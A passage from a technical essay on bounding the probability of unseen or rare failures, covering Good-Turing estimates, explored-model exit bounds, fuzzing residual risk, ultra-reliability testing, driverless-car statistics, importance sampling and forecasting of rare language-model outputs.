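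The second problem with the printed formula is that it divides the width of each interval by the number of transitions to cover them all at once, when it should divide the error probability. With 100 transitions and 1,000 samples of a pair, the width becomes 0.00043 instead of 0.064. An unseen transition with an estimate of 0 then has an upper bound of 0.00043, a seventh of the rule-of-three bound for even a single transition.

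### How the bound grows with the horizon

In the running example without *finished*, an upper bound of 0.003 per visit gives a worst-case risk of 1 − 0.997^T after T visits. The risk is 0.03 for 10 visits, 0.26 for 100 and 1 over an unlimited horizon.

Replacing 0.003 with the exact bound gives 1 − δ^(T/n), which is 1 − δ, or 0.95, when T equals n. A clean test of 1,000 visits therefore gives almost no assurance about the next 1,000, and a useful bound requires a test much longer than the period of use. To show that the risk over 100 visits is at most 1%, the analyst needs about 29,800 clean samples. Testing complete runs of 100 visits would take the same amount of data, about 298 runs, so modelling the single step saves no testing here.

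An unlimited horizon is less of a problem if runs end by themselves, because the risk depends on how many times a run can visit the risky pair before it ends. The machine that could finish its job had a worst-case risk of only 0.058, because each visit is at least 16 times as likely to finish the job as to cause a failure.

Larger models add another source of pessimism. Suppose a run passes once through each of 100 different state-action pairs, and each pair has 1,000 samples without a failure. An interval MDP divides δ among the 100 pairs, which gives each an upper bound of 0.0076. The verifier then sets every pair to its upper bound in the same run, which gives a worst-case risk of 0.53. But as in the earlier case of ten machines, the samples together give a 95% upper bound of 0.003 on the sum of the failure probabilities, and the risk of the whole run is no greater than that sum.

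The difference arises because the intervals treat each pair separately, so all 100 pairs can be near their limits at once, although the record as a whole makes that extremely unlikely. Allowing the worst case to change between visits to the same pair does not cause the difference. Suilen, Badings and colleagues cite a proof that this freedom leaves the robust value unchanged when the sets for different pairs are independent and policies depend only on the current state.

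Knowing that transitions share a cause can recover part of the loss. Schnitzer and colleagues pool the counts of transitions that have the same probability because they depend on the same component. If all 100 pairs share one failure probability, the analyst has 100,000 samples without a failure. The bound per visit falls to 0.00003, and the risk over the run is again about 0.003.

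## Bounding the chance that a new run leaves the explored model

For a run through 100 state-action pairs, separate bounds on each pair gave a worst-case risk of 0.53, although the same data limit the risk to 0.003. An analyst can avoid this looseness by counting whole runs instead of single transitions. The explored model contains every transition that occurred in at least one recorded run. The analyst then bounds the exit probability, the chance that a new run uses at least one transition outside the explored model.

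The exit probability covers all missing transitions together, including those into states nobody has listed, so the analyst does not have to divide δ among them. If a verifier finds that no path through the explored model leads to a failure, the probability that a new run fails is at most the exit probability.

### Leaving out one run at a time

Suppose that the machine in the example can also jam or run hot, and that five runs gave this record:

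```
run 1:  working → finished
run 2:  working → jammed → working → finished
run 3:  working → jammed → working → finished
run 4:  working → hot → working → finished
run 5:  working → finished
```

To estimate the exit probability, the analyst sets aside each of the five runs in turn and checks whether it would leave the model built from the other four. This applies the check behind the Good-Turing estimator to runs. Only run 4 would leave the model, so the estimate is 1/5.

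Run 4 has two transitions that no other run contains, one into *hot* and one out of it, but the run counts only once. Dividing the number of such transitions by the number of runs would give 2/5. That ratio estimates the average number of new transitions per run, which is never below the exit probability and can be far above it when several new transitions tend to occur in the same run.

Like the Good-Turing estimator, this estimate is slightly too high on average. For runs, the excess can be larger than 1/n, because a new run that stays inside the model can contain several transitions that each appear in only one recorded run, with a different recorded run for each. If no run contains more than K different transitions, the excess is at most K/n. For 1,000 runs with up to 20 different transitions each, this bound is 0.02.

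If every transition in the record occurs in at least two runs, the estimate is 0 and the analyst again needs an upper bound. The simplest method is to fix the explored model and then record fresh runs. Each fresh run either stays inside the model or leaves it, so the Clopper-Pearson bound applies. If 1,000 fresh runs all stay inside, the exit probability is below 0.003 with 95% confidence. An analyst who has only 1,000 runs in total could build the model from 200 and test it on the other 800, which gives a bound of 0.0037 if none of them leaves. If some do leave, the analyst may add their transitions to the model. The test's bound remains valid because adding transitions cannot make a new run more likely to leave the model.

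### A bound that uses every run twice

The scenario approach, a method from control engineering, bounds this probability without setting runs aside. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes its general form. After a solution is computed that fits all the samples, the method then gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence, on the probability that a new sample violates the solution. Here the solution is the explored model, and a run violates it by leaving the model.

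Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2022), in *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems*, applied this to systems in which only the starting point is random. The observer sees a label for the region the system is in, such as a cell of a grid, but not the exact state. The method cuts each recorded run into overlapping sequences of ℓ labels, and each observed sequence becomes a state of a finite model. One sequence can follow another if its first ℓ−1 labels match the other's last ℓ−1. A run can leave this model only if it contains a sequence that never occurred in the data.

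The main theorem depends on a number s, the smallest number of the n recorded runs that together contain every observed sequence. With probability at least 1 − δ, a new run of the same length leaves the model with probability at most ε(s, n, δ), where ε is the solution of a polynomial equation.

A short counting argument gives a weaker version. Choose any s of the n runs and build a model from them alone. If the exit probability of this model is above ε, the other n − s runs all stay inside it with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−s). There are C(n, s) ways to choose the s runs, and the analyst learns s only from the data, so each of its n possible values gets an equal share of δ. This leads to

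n × C(n, s) × (1 − ε)^(n−s) = δ.

For n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and s = 1, the solution is 0.017. For the same values, the polynomial equation gives 0.0068, about twice the bound for a single named failure. It gives 0.011 at s = 3 and 0.022 at s = 10.

The number of states does not appear in these formulas, so a system with thousands of states can have a small bound if a few runs visit them all. In the record of five runs, s is 2 because runs 2 and 4 together contain every observed transition. Any run with a transition found in no other run must be one of the s runs, so s/n is never below the leave-one-out estimate.

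In one experiment, Coppola and colleagues trained an agent to reach a target in a square area while avoiding obstacles. They then recorded 10,000 runs of 40 steps from random starting points, with labels for free space, obstacle and target. The runs contained 27 different sequences of 27 labels, and three runs were enough to cover them all. At an error probability of 10^−12, the theorem limits the exit probability to 0.00406. Every path through the model reached the target and avoided the obstacles, so the agent does the same with probability at least 0.9959.

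For this one property, a direct test would have given a tighter bound. All 10,000 runs succeeded, so the exact upper bound on the failure probability is 0.0028 at the same confidence. The model's bound is higher, but it covers every property of the labels over 40 steps, including properties chosen after seeing the data.

### Why the run length matters

The bound holds only for runs as long as the recorded ones. Coppola and colleagues illustrate this with a number between 0 and 1 that halves at every step until it is at most λ, then jumps back above one half. If λ is 0.0001 and someone records 1,000 single steps from random starting points, each step has a 0.0001 chance of being the jump, so the jump is absent from the record 90% of the time. But every run makes the jump within 15 steps, wherever it starts, so a run of 15 steps can be certain to leave the explored model even when a single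 step is unlikely to.

*Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems* (Banse, Romao and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme example. A system has two regions, a and b. From part of a, it moves onto a thin line inside b and then straight back to a. From anywhere else in b, it stays in b. Random starting points hit the line with probability 0, so a model built from single steps includes the transitions from a to b and from b to b, but not the return from b to a. It allows the sequence a, b, b, which is impossible, and excludes a, b, a, which happens every time the system moves from a to b. More single-step samples would never correct this. A model that conditions on the last two regions does correct it, provided that its data come from longer runs. Banse and colleagues assume that the probabilities in their models are exact, so their convergence theorem gives no bound for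 a finite sample.

Extending a bound to longer runs requires some knowledge of the system. Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2024), in *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration*, compare two ways of doing this on a simple linear system. Two million runs of four steps gave a bound of 0.0123. The first method used a limit on how fast the system can spread or squeeze sets of states to extend this bound to a fifth step, but this multiplied the bound by 11.4, to 0.141. The second method used the fact that the system always settles into one region of the grid within five steps and stays there. With one million runs of five steps, it gave a bound of 0.062 that holds for runs of any length.

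### Why the policy matters

A bound on a single transition holds for every policy because the next-state probabilities depend only on the state and the action, but a bound on runs may fail when the policy changes. If the policy in the data rarely chose *override*, few recorded runs show what *override* does, and runs under a new policy that always chooses it may leave the explored model immediately.

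Changing the policy weakens the bound by a limited factor if the old policy could take every action in every state. If the new policy makes no sequence of actions more than c times as likely as the old one did, whatever states occur along the way, then every run is at most c times as likely as before. The probability of leaving the explored model therefore also grows by at most a factor of c. For example, if the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a fair coin at each of ten steps, a new policy that fixes all ten choices has c = 2^10 = 1,024. A bound of 0.003 then exceeds 1 and is useless. A policy that fixes only three of the choices and tosses the coin for the rest has c = 8, which raises the bound to 0.024.

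Coppola and colleagues prove a result with the same factor for deterministic systems. If the data come from uniformly random actions, the bound for arbitrary actions is the original bound multiplied by the number of possible action sequences. They show that this factor can be exact, because a starting point may lead out of the model under only one of the sequences.

They tested this on a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They recorded a million runs, each with five decisions between two possible actions. The bound was 0.00075 for random actions and 0.024 for arbitrary ones, 32 times as high. They also tried training a controller first, on 50,000 runs, and then testing it on the other 950,000. Because the controller was fixed before the test, the factor of 32 did not apply, and the bound was 0.0143. This controller also reached the goal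 about 39 steps sooner on average. However, each new task requires a new controller and a new test, while the model built from random actions can be reused.

### The same estimate in software testing

Software testers face this problem on a much larger scale. A fuzzer feeds randomly altered inputs to a program and detects crashes. After a day without a crash, the tester has to decide whether to stop. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats this as the ecologist's problem of unseen species. Each input corresponds to a caught animal, and the path it takes through the program's code corresponds to the animal's species. The Good-Turing estimator gives the chance that the next input takes a new path.

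Böhme demonstrated this with the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. The last row of the table adds the rule of three for crashes:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |
| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
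| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Rule-of-three bound on a crash | 0.05 in a million | 0.02 in a million |

New paths had become about nine times rarer, but without the estimate a tester would see mainly the time since the last new path, which suggested that discoveries were speeding up. That time is a poor guide because it can change by a factor of 10,000 within a minute.

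*STADS* uses the chance of a new path as an upper limit on the chance of a new vulnerability, since an input that exposes one would count as a new species. For crashes alone, the rule of three gives a limit about 30 times lower after 24 hours, because "any crash" is a single event the tester named in advance. The estimate for new paths is more useful for deciding whether further testing would find anything, and it also covers failures that do not crash the program, provided they occur only on new paths.

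When testers count pieces of code instead of complete paths, one input can add many new pieces at once. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) distinguishes three quantities, each at least as large as the one before: the chance that the next input reveals a bug, the chance that it covers any new code, and the average number of new pieces it covers. The usual singleton count estimates the third. If only one input enters a function with 50 pieces of code, it adds 50 singletons. The leave-one-out count of runs avoids this error by counting that input once.

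These estimates apply only to the inputs that the fuzzer can produce by altering its starting files. An attacker who writes a malicious file by hand is not limited to these inputs.

Most modern fuzzers also change their sampling as they run, because they save each input that reaches new code and alter it further. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the result adaptive bias, because the chance of finding a given error rises during the campaign. Suppose a crash requires two conditions, which a random input meets with probabilities 1/100,000 and 1/1,000. After 100,000 inputs without a crash, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.00003. If the fuzzer then finds an input that meets the first condition and alters only the rest of it, each new input crashes the program with probability 0.001, about 33 times the bound. Böhme and colleagues propose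 two classes of estimators to correct for this.

The libjpeg-turbo campaign may show the same bias. After 24 hours, an estimator based on paths seen once or twice gave a total of about 5,200 paths, but AFL had already found 5,392 after seven days. This estimator tends to underestimate even with independent samples, so adaptive bias may not be the only cause of the low estimate.

Lee and Böhme (2023) estimate the probability that a program reaches a particular state, such as an error that no test has triggered. They start with Laplace smoothing and the Good-Turing estimator, which use no knowledge of the program, and then account for the dependencies between the program's states. For example, if 1,000 runs never entered a certain branch, Laplace smoothing gives the branch a probability of about 0.001. It gives the same probability to an error behind ten further conditions inside the branch,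 although the program must enter the branch to reach the error and so cannot reach the error more often than the branch.

### Data from one long run

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* notes that scenario bounds typically require independent runs from the same distribution. A machine that has been operating for a year may have produced only one run. The leave-one-out check then fails, because a state's neighbours in time are not a representative sample of the rest of the run.

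*Just Wing It* shows how badly the Good-Turing estimate can fail for a "sticky" Markov chain, which usually stays where it is and occasionally jumps to a random state. Suppose the chain jumps with probability 0.1 per step and has a million equally likely states. In 1,000 steps it visits about 100 of them, so the missing mass is 0.9999. But a state is a singleton only if the chain leaves it on the next step. This happens about ten times, so the Good-Turing estimate is about 0.01. Longer stays produce repeats, which lower the estimate even though the chain hasn't reached any new states.

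The paper's remedy is to leave out a window of time instead of one sample. For each step i, the windowed estimator checks whether the state at step i also occurs at least τ steps away in the run. The estimate is the proportion of steps for which it does not. With τ = 1, this is the ordinary Good-Turing estimate. With τ = 100 in the example, the chain almost never stays in one state long enough to reach outside the window, so the estimate is close to 1.

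The window τ has to be long enough that the chain's state at the end barely depends on its state at the start. This time is usually measured by the mixing time, the number of steps after which the chain's distribution is close to its long-run distribution from any starting state. If τ is somewhat longer than the mixing time, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most a constant times τ/n. With the best window, the error is of order (mixing time)/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and no estimator can improve on that order in the worst case. A run of 1,000 steps with a mixing time of 20 is therefore roughly as informative as 50 independent samples.

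The theorem requires the user to choose the window without looking at the data, but the mixing time is usually unknown. Suppose a machine has two modes with separate sets of states, and switches between them with probability 0.00001 per step. A run of 1,000 steps has a 99% chance of staying in one mode. It may visit every state of that mode many times and appear well mixed, so any window that looks reasonable gives an estimate near 0. Yet over time the machine spends half of its steps in the other mode. The true mixing time is about 35,000 steps, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a run this short.

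*Missing Mass in Markov Chains* (Skorski, 2020) proved the first upper bound at a stated confidence for which the error probability falls exponentially. The proofs for independent samples rely on negative association, which Markov chains can violate. If the chain can reach state A only through state B, a run that missed B also missed A, so missing one state makes missing the other more likely. Skorski instead limits the time the chain takes to reach any given set of states. Let T be the longest average time, from any start, to reach a set that holds at least half of the long-run probability. The probability that a run of n steps misses a set with long-run probability q is then at most e^(−cnq/T), where c is a constant. The n steps therefore count as about n/T independent ones. The theorem limits how far the missing mass can rise above a value that depends on the unknown distribution, so an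 analyst cannot compute a bound from the record alone.

All of these results assume that the system keeps moving among its states forever, so they do not cover a machine that stops permanently at its first failure. A simpler method is available when the machine is a Markov chain that keeps returning to one known state, such as *idle*. The pieces of a long run between successive returns are then independent and have the same distribution, so the analyst can treat each piece as a separate run. The bounds on the exit probability apply to one cycle from *idle* to *idle*, and the analyst does not need to know the mixing time.

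### States that never recur exactly

No two recorded values of a continuous quantity, such as a robot's position or a machine's temperature, agree exactly. Every sample is then a singleton, so the Good-Turing estimate is 1 however much data there is. The analyst therefore has to decide which states to treat as the same.

One option is to divide the states into regions. Coarse regions soon appear in the data and give a low exit probability, but the explored model then gives little information about what the system does. Coppola and colleagues describe a region from which most points lead to safety and a small part leads to danger. If every real run enters the region through the small part, it always ends in danger, but it may appear safe in a model built from single steps. Finer regions or longer label sequences would separate the two cases but require more data. In the tests with the car,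 the number of different transitions levelled off as the data grew when the sequences were short, but was still rising after a million runs for the longer sequences.

Another option is to count a new state as familiar if it lies within a distance r of some recorded one. The missing mass is then the probability that a new sample is farther than r from all the old ones, which Maurer (2022) studies in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*. The Good-Turing estimator becomes the proportion of samples that are farther than r from every other sample. With n samples, it still overestimates the missing mass by at most 1/n on average, and its typical error is at most √(7/n), or 0.084 for 1,000 samples.

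Maurer also gives an upper bound that an analyst can compute. Go through the samples in order and let T be the proportion of the last m that were farther than r from every earlier sample when they arrived. With probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ 2T + 2.9 × ln(1/δ)/m.

The bound holds because each arriving sample is new with probability equal to the missing mass at that moment, which is never below the final missing mass. If the final missing mass were large, many samples would have been new on arrival. The argument requires only that the covered region never shrinks, so it works equally well for whole runs and the transitions they contain. If all 1,000 samples lie within r of the first one, T is 0 for the other 999 and the bound is 0.0086 at δ = 0.05.

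The missing mass depends strongly on the radius r. For 1,000 positions spread evenly along a one-metre track, it is about 0.82 at a radius of 0.1 millimetres, 0.14 at 1 millimetre and below 0.0001 at 5 millimetres. For 1,000 positions spread evenly over a square metre, it is about 0.92 at 5 millimetres. Each further dimension requires far more samples to reach the same missing mass, unless the system uses only a small part of the available space.

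In high dimensions, the missing mass can also vary widely from sample to sample. Maurer describes a distribution in which nearly all points lie on the surface of a sphere, more than r apart, and a few lie at its centre, within r of all the others. The missing mass is close to 1 until a point lands at the centre, and then it drops to 0. At some sample sizes, this happens half of the time. No method can then estimate the average missing mass well, but the estimator above still tracks the missing mass of the actual sample, which is the only one a verifier needs.

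A low missing mass within r is evidence of safety only if nearby states behave alike. Engineers often justify this assumption with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the next state can change when the present state changes by a given amount. Suppose two states one millimetre apart can lead to positions at most three millimetres apart. If an observed transition ends ten millimetres from a hazard, any transition that starts within one millimetre of it ends at least seven millimetres from the hazard. No such constant exists at the edge of a cliff or at the point where a part breaks, because two starting points can be arbitrarily close while only one leads to failure.

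### Why a neural model's small probability is not a bound

A neural network that predicts the next state usually gives a positive probability even to outcomes that never occurred in its training data. Like a smoothed estimate, this probability depends on how the network was built and trained, so it is not an upper bound on the outcome's true probability.

The running example shows this in the smallest possible network, which has a single adjustable number that sets the probability of *failed*. Training changes the number step by step to make the data more probable, and with 1,000 samples and no failure, every step lowers the probability of *failed*. After many steps, this probability is close to 1 divided by the step size times the number of steps. With a step size of 0.1, it is 0.001 after 10,000 steps and 0.00001 after a million. Both values come from the same data, which support an upper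 bound of 0.003. A larger network may do better if it has learned from similar machines that did fail, but its output still has no error probability δ.

Language models provide a case in which theory connects unseen outcomes to singletons. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. They assume ideal training data of n independent documents, each with at most one such fact and no errors. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur in real text with the same probability on average. They prove that, with probability at least 99% over the training data,

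rate of false statements ≥ G − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible false statements) − 7/√n,

where G is the proportion of facts that appear exactly once. The result also assumes that all statements missing from the data are, on average, equally likely to be true.

The proof starts from the missing mass, the share of future text made up of facts absent from the training data, which is about G. A calibrated model has to give about that much probability to statements that are not in its training data. The training data doesn't show which of these statements are true, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements. If half of the posts about people's lunches appear only once, about half of the lunches a calibrated model describes are made up. There is no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times,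 such as the titles of well-known articles. Further training can reduce the rate of false statements, but the model then becomes less well calibrated.

By the same reasoning, a learned model of a machine can be calibrated and still miss a possible failure. If 12 of 1,000 samples are singletons, a calibrated network should assign a total probability of about 0.012 to successors absent from the data. It could assign almost all of that probability to successors that cannot occur, leaving almost none for the one failure that can. Someone searching for failures by generating runs from the network would then see many impossible events and miss the real failure.

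An analyst can still get a valid bound for a neural model by testing it as a whole. A run counts as leaving the explored model if it contains a real transition to which the network assigned a probability below some threshold, such as 0.0001, or a next state farther than r from the network's prediction. The analyst fixes the network and the threshold, then records 1,000 new runs. If none of them leaves the model, then with 95% confidence, the probability that another run of the same length under the same policy will leave it is below 0.003.

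## Bounding rates too small to test directly

By the rule of three, it takes about three billion trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below 10^−9. At one trial per second, these would take 95 years. The running example has 1,000 samples, which is three million times too few.

Safety rules set limits this low. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites limits of 10^−9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil aircraft, excluding software faults, and 10^−12 per hour for a processor that controls urban trains. The aircraft limit is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in 30 years. Over that time, a system that only just meets the limit has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure across the fleet, and each aircraft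 carries many systems.

### Why faster testing and debugging fall short

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer that is allowed to fail with probability 10^−9 in a ten-hour mission. A single test unit would run for an average of 10^10 hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 units running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

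They also examined two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the bugs that testers have already removed, using a reliability growth model. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these probabilities predicts that each further bug will be about four times rarer than the last. At ten inputs per second, the requirement is a failure probability of 2.8 × 10^−15 per input, which the program should meet after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take testers 340,000 years on average.

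The other shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time. If a system receives one input per day and a tester can check an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs per second, so testing at that speed saves no time.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure should give even odds to another t hours without one. This person would need to see a billion hours without a failure before giving even odds to a billion more.

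### The case of driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applies this arithmetic to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

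Ten years later, Waymo has almost exactly the mileage in the first calculation. In September 2026, it reported more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas, up to the end of June. Its driverless cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes in 2025, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. Two deaths in 270 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, below the human figure, but the 95% upper bound is 2.3, about twice the human figure.

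Waymo may have caused neither death. In Tempe, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, a motorcycle ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit the motorcycle. But the human rate also includes deaths in which one of the drivers was blameless, so an analyst who leaves out crashes in which the Waymo was blameless has to do the same for human drivers. The national rate is also only a rough comparison. Waymo advises against using national averages because crash rates vary a great deal from place to place.

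For less rare outcomes, the data are decisive. Waymo's safety page reports about three crashes causing death or serious injury over 220.6 million miles, up to March 2026. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 50. The 95% upper bound for three events over that distance is 0.035 per million miles, compared with a human rate of 0.23. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by American insurers, counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles.

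Waymo collected these miles by running a taxi service. Kalra and Paddock had asked whether test drives could show that self-driving cars were safe before the public used them, and test drives still cannot show this for deaths.

### Four ways to replace the missing data

Analysts who need a smaller bound than their trials support have to bring in information from elsewhere. Four common methods do this, each with its own assumption:

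| Method | Assumption in place of data | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling and splitting | The simulator contains every route to failure, with the right probabilities | A missing route adds nothing to the estimate, however many runs the analyst simulates |
| Extrapolation from near misses | Failure is the far end of something measurable, and the tail keeps its shape | The estimate can be thousands of times too low |
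| Pooling | Several transitions share one unknown parameter | A dangerous transition hides among safe ones |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | The analyst's confidence before the test is justified | An unsafe system passes much more often than 5% of the time |

### Making failures common in a simulator

Suppose that the machine fails only if three faults occur in a row, each with probability 0.001. The failure probability is then 10^−9, and a plain simulation would need billions of runs to produce a single failure. Importance sampling uses a more dangerous model instead and corrects for the difference:

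1. Raise the probability of each fault to 0.5. One run in eight now fails.
2. Give each failing run a weight, which is its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. Here the weight is (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10^−9.
3. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of runs. The result is close to 1/8 × 8 × 10^−9 = 10^−9.

*Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the general formula, in which p is the original model, q the altered one and N the number of runs:

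estimate = (1/N) × sum over failing runs of p(run)/q(run).

The estimate is exactly right on average, provided q can produce every failing run that p can. With 1,000 runs, the estimate's typical error in the example is 8%. A plain simulation would need about 140 billion runs to be as precise.

Finding a good q is difficult. *Path-ZVA* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2018) analyses the graph of a Markov chain to find the paths to failure with the fewest rare transitions, then makes the transitions towards failure more likely. It estimates the probability that the chain fails before returning to a starting state, which is the risk per cycle for a machine that keeps returning to *idle*. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) improves q in rounds, but the first q must already produce at least a few runs with the rare property.

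Splitting estimates a small failure probability without changing the simulator's probabilities. The analyst marks stages on the way to failure, for example nine stages that a run reaches with probability 0.1 each, given that it reached the one before. Whenever a run reaches a new stage, the simulator makes copies of it, which then continue independently. The analyst multiplies the observed fractions of runs that reach each stage to estimate the failure probability. With 1,000 copies at each stage, this takes 9,000 partial runs and the typical relative error is about 28%. Splitting works even if the analyst cannot see or change the probabilities inside the simulator. But it does not help with a failure that happens in one step, such as the transition from *working* to *failed*, because there is no stage in between.

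**A transition with probability zero.** If the simulator is a model learned from the 1,000 samples in the running example, neither importance sampling nor splitting can find the failure, because the model gives *failed* probability 0. In importance sampling, the analyst can raise this probability to 0.5 in the altered model so that half of the simulated steps end in failure, but each failing run has weight 0/0.5 = 0, so the estimate is 0 for any number of runs. In splitting, no copy ever takes the transition. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) uses an altered distribution q with the same support as the original distribution p. This ensures that q includes every failure that p includes, but does not help if p leaves a failure out.

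The machine with three faults has the same problem. If the analyst estimates each fault's probability from 1,000 samples, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the three faults never appears in its samples. In that case, the learned model gives the whole sequence probability 0.

An interval Markov chain avoids this because its upper bounds are positive. Suppose that none of the three faults occurred in 1,000 samples each. With δ = 0.05 divided among them, each has an upper bound of 0.0041, and the worst case for the sequence is 0.0041³, or 7 × 10^−8. The analyst can reuse the same simulation runs for every chain within the intervals, changing only the weights. In a larger model, the analyst searches for the chain with the highest weighted average. That search also favours chains whose averages are high by chance, so the analyst should simulate the chosen chain with fresh runs.

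The bound of 7 × 10^−8 comes from 3,000 samples, while 3,000 direct trials of the whole machine would give 0.001. The difference depends entirely on the claim that failure requires three separate faults that occur independently. Both papers from 1993 dispute this claim for software, where engineers hoped to build very reliable systems by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard and each version fails on 1% of those and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 10,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in 100 million, but they actually fail together on one in a million.

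**Routes nobody looked for.** The main objection to importance sampling is that it looks precise even when it has missed most of the risk. Suppose the simulator also contains a direct route from *working* to *failed*, with probability 10^−7, and the analyst altered only the three known faults. In 1,000 runs, the direct route has a 0.01% chance of appearing. So in 99.99% of studies, the analyst reports a failure probability of about 10^−9 with an error of 8%, when the true value is 100 times higher. The estimator is still unbiased, because in the remaining studies a single run with a weight near 1 raises the estimate to about 0.001.

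*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which it is hard to find even one input that makes a model behave in a certain way, so importance sampling will probably return 0.

One reply is to run some of the simulations with the original model. If a million of these runs contain no unexpected failure, the rule of three limits the total probability of all the unexplored routes to 3 × 10^−6. A limit of 10^−9 requires three billion such runs, the same number as on the road, but computers can sometimes do that many. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing the complete system may be feasible when testing is automatic or when engineers have high confidence in a realistic simulation. It describes road vehicles as a harder case because they constantly interact with a wide variety of surroundings.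 Simulated runs also cannot reveal a route that the simulator does not include.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Samples without a failure can still show how close the machine came to failing. Suppose the machine fails when its load exceeds 100, and the tester recorded the load in all 1,000 samples. The load exceeded 50 in 100 samples, 60 in 10 samples and 70 in one. Each threshold was therefore exceeded a tenth as often as the one ten units below it. If this pattern continues, the load exceeds 100 with probability 10^−6. The rule of three, which uses only the absence of failures, gives an upper bound of 0.003.

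Extreme-value theory provides a reason to expect such regularity. For most smooth distributions, the part above a high threshold has nearly the same form. If a value exceeds the threshold, the chance that it does so by more than x is about

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is 0, this becomes e^(−x/σ), the steady decline in the example. A positive ξ means a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means that the values have a maximum. The analyst chooses a threshold, fits σ and ξ to the samples above it, and evaluates the formula at the failure point.

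The result is very sensitive to ξ. In the example, the threshold is 50, σ is 4.3, and 100 samples lie above the threshold. With that many samples, the typical error in ξ is about 0.1.

| Shape ξ | Estimated probability of a load above 100 |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 (the load can never exceed 93) |
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 47 in a million |
| 0.2 | 250 in a million |

These cases are barely distinguishable in the data. The choice of distribution family matters even more. A normal distribution that matches the observed frequencies above 50 and 60 predicts 0.4 samples above 70, and the exponential tail predicts one, so a record with one sample above 70 fits both. But the normal distribution gives a probability of 4 × 10^−11 of exceeding 100, which is 25,000 times lower than the exponential tail gives.

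*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) studies this problem in real models. A company may evaluate a language model on a few thousand queries and then release it to answer many millions. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model responds to it with a given harmful output. The paper uses the elicitation probabilities in an evaluation set to forecast the fraction of queries in use whose elicitation probability will exceed a threshold. The tests focused on cases where that fraction is below 1/m for an evaluation with m queries, so the evaluation would typically contain no such query. A fit with ξ = 0, called a Gumbel tail, predicted these fractions well in all settings. A log-normal fit moderately underestimated the extreme elicitation probabilities, and so greatly underestimated the fraction of dangerous queries.

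The usual objection is that many failures give no warning. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software fails on particular combinations of events that nobody would suspect, not because some measurable stress was too high. A program can run correctly at every load up to 99 when a certain file is present, but crash at a load of exactly 64 when the file is missing. The objection is weaker for elicitation probabilities, because they measure the harmful behaviour itself rather than a stress that might lead to it. The analyst can also check the method by forecasting from a small part of the data and comparing the forecast with the rest, but this check covers only the range of the data and queries of the same type. If users start searching for queries that break the model, their queries no longer come from the distribution that the evaluation sampled.

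**Extrapolating inside the model.** Wu and Hilton study a setting in which the analyst has the whole language model and can inspect its internal state. Inputs come from a known distribution, the model outputs the token (a word or part of a word) that it ranks highest, and the analyst wants the probability that this is a certain rare token. Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce it. Wu and Hilton also wanted a method that works when this search fails, and propose one called Quadratic Logit Decomposition:

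1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activation for each, which is the list of numbers from which the model computes its ranking.
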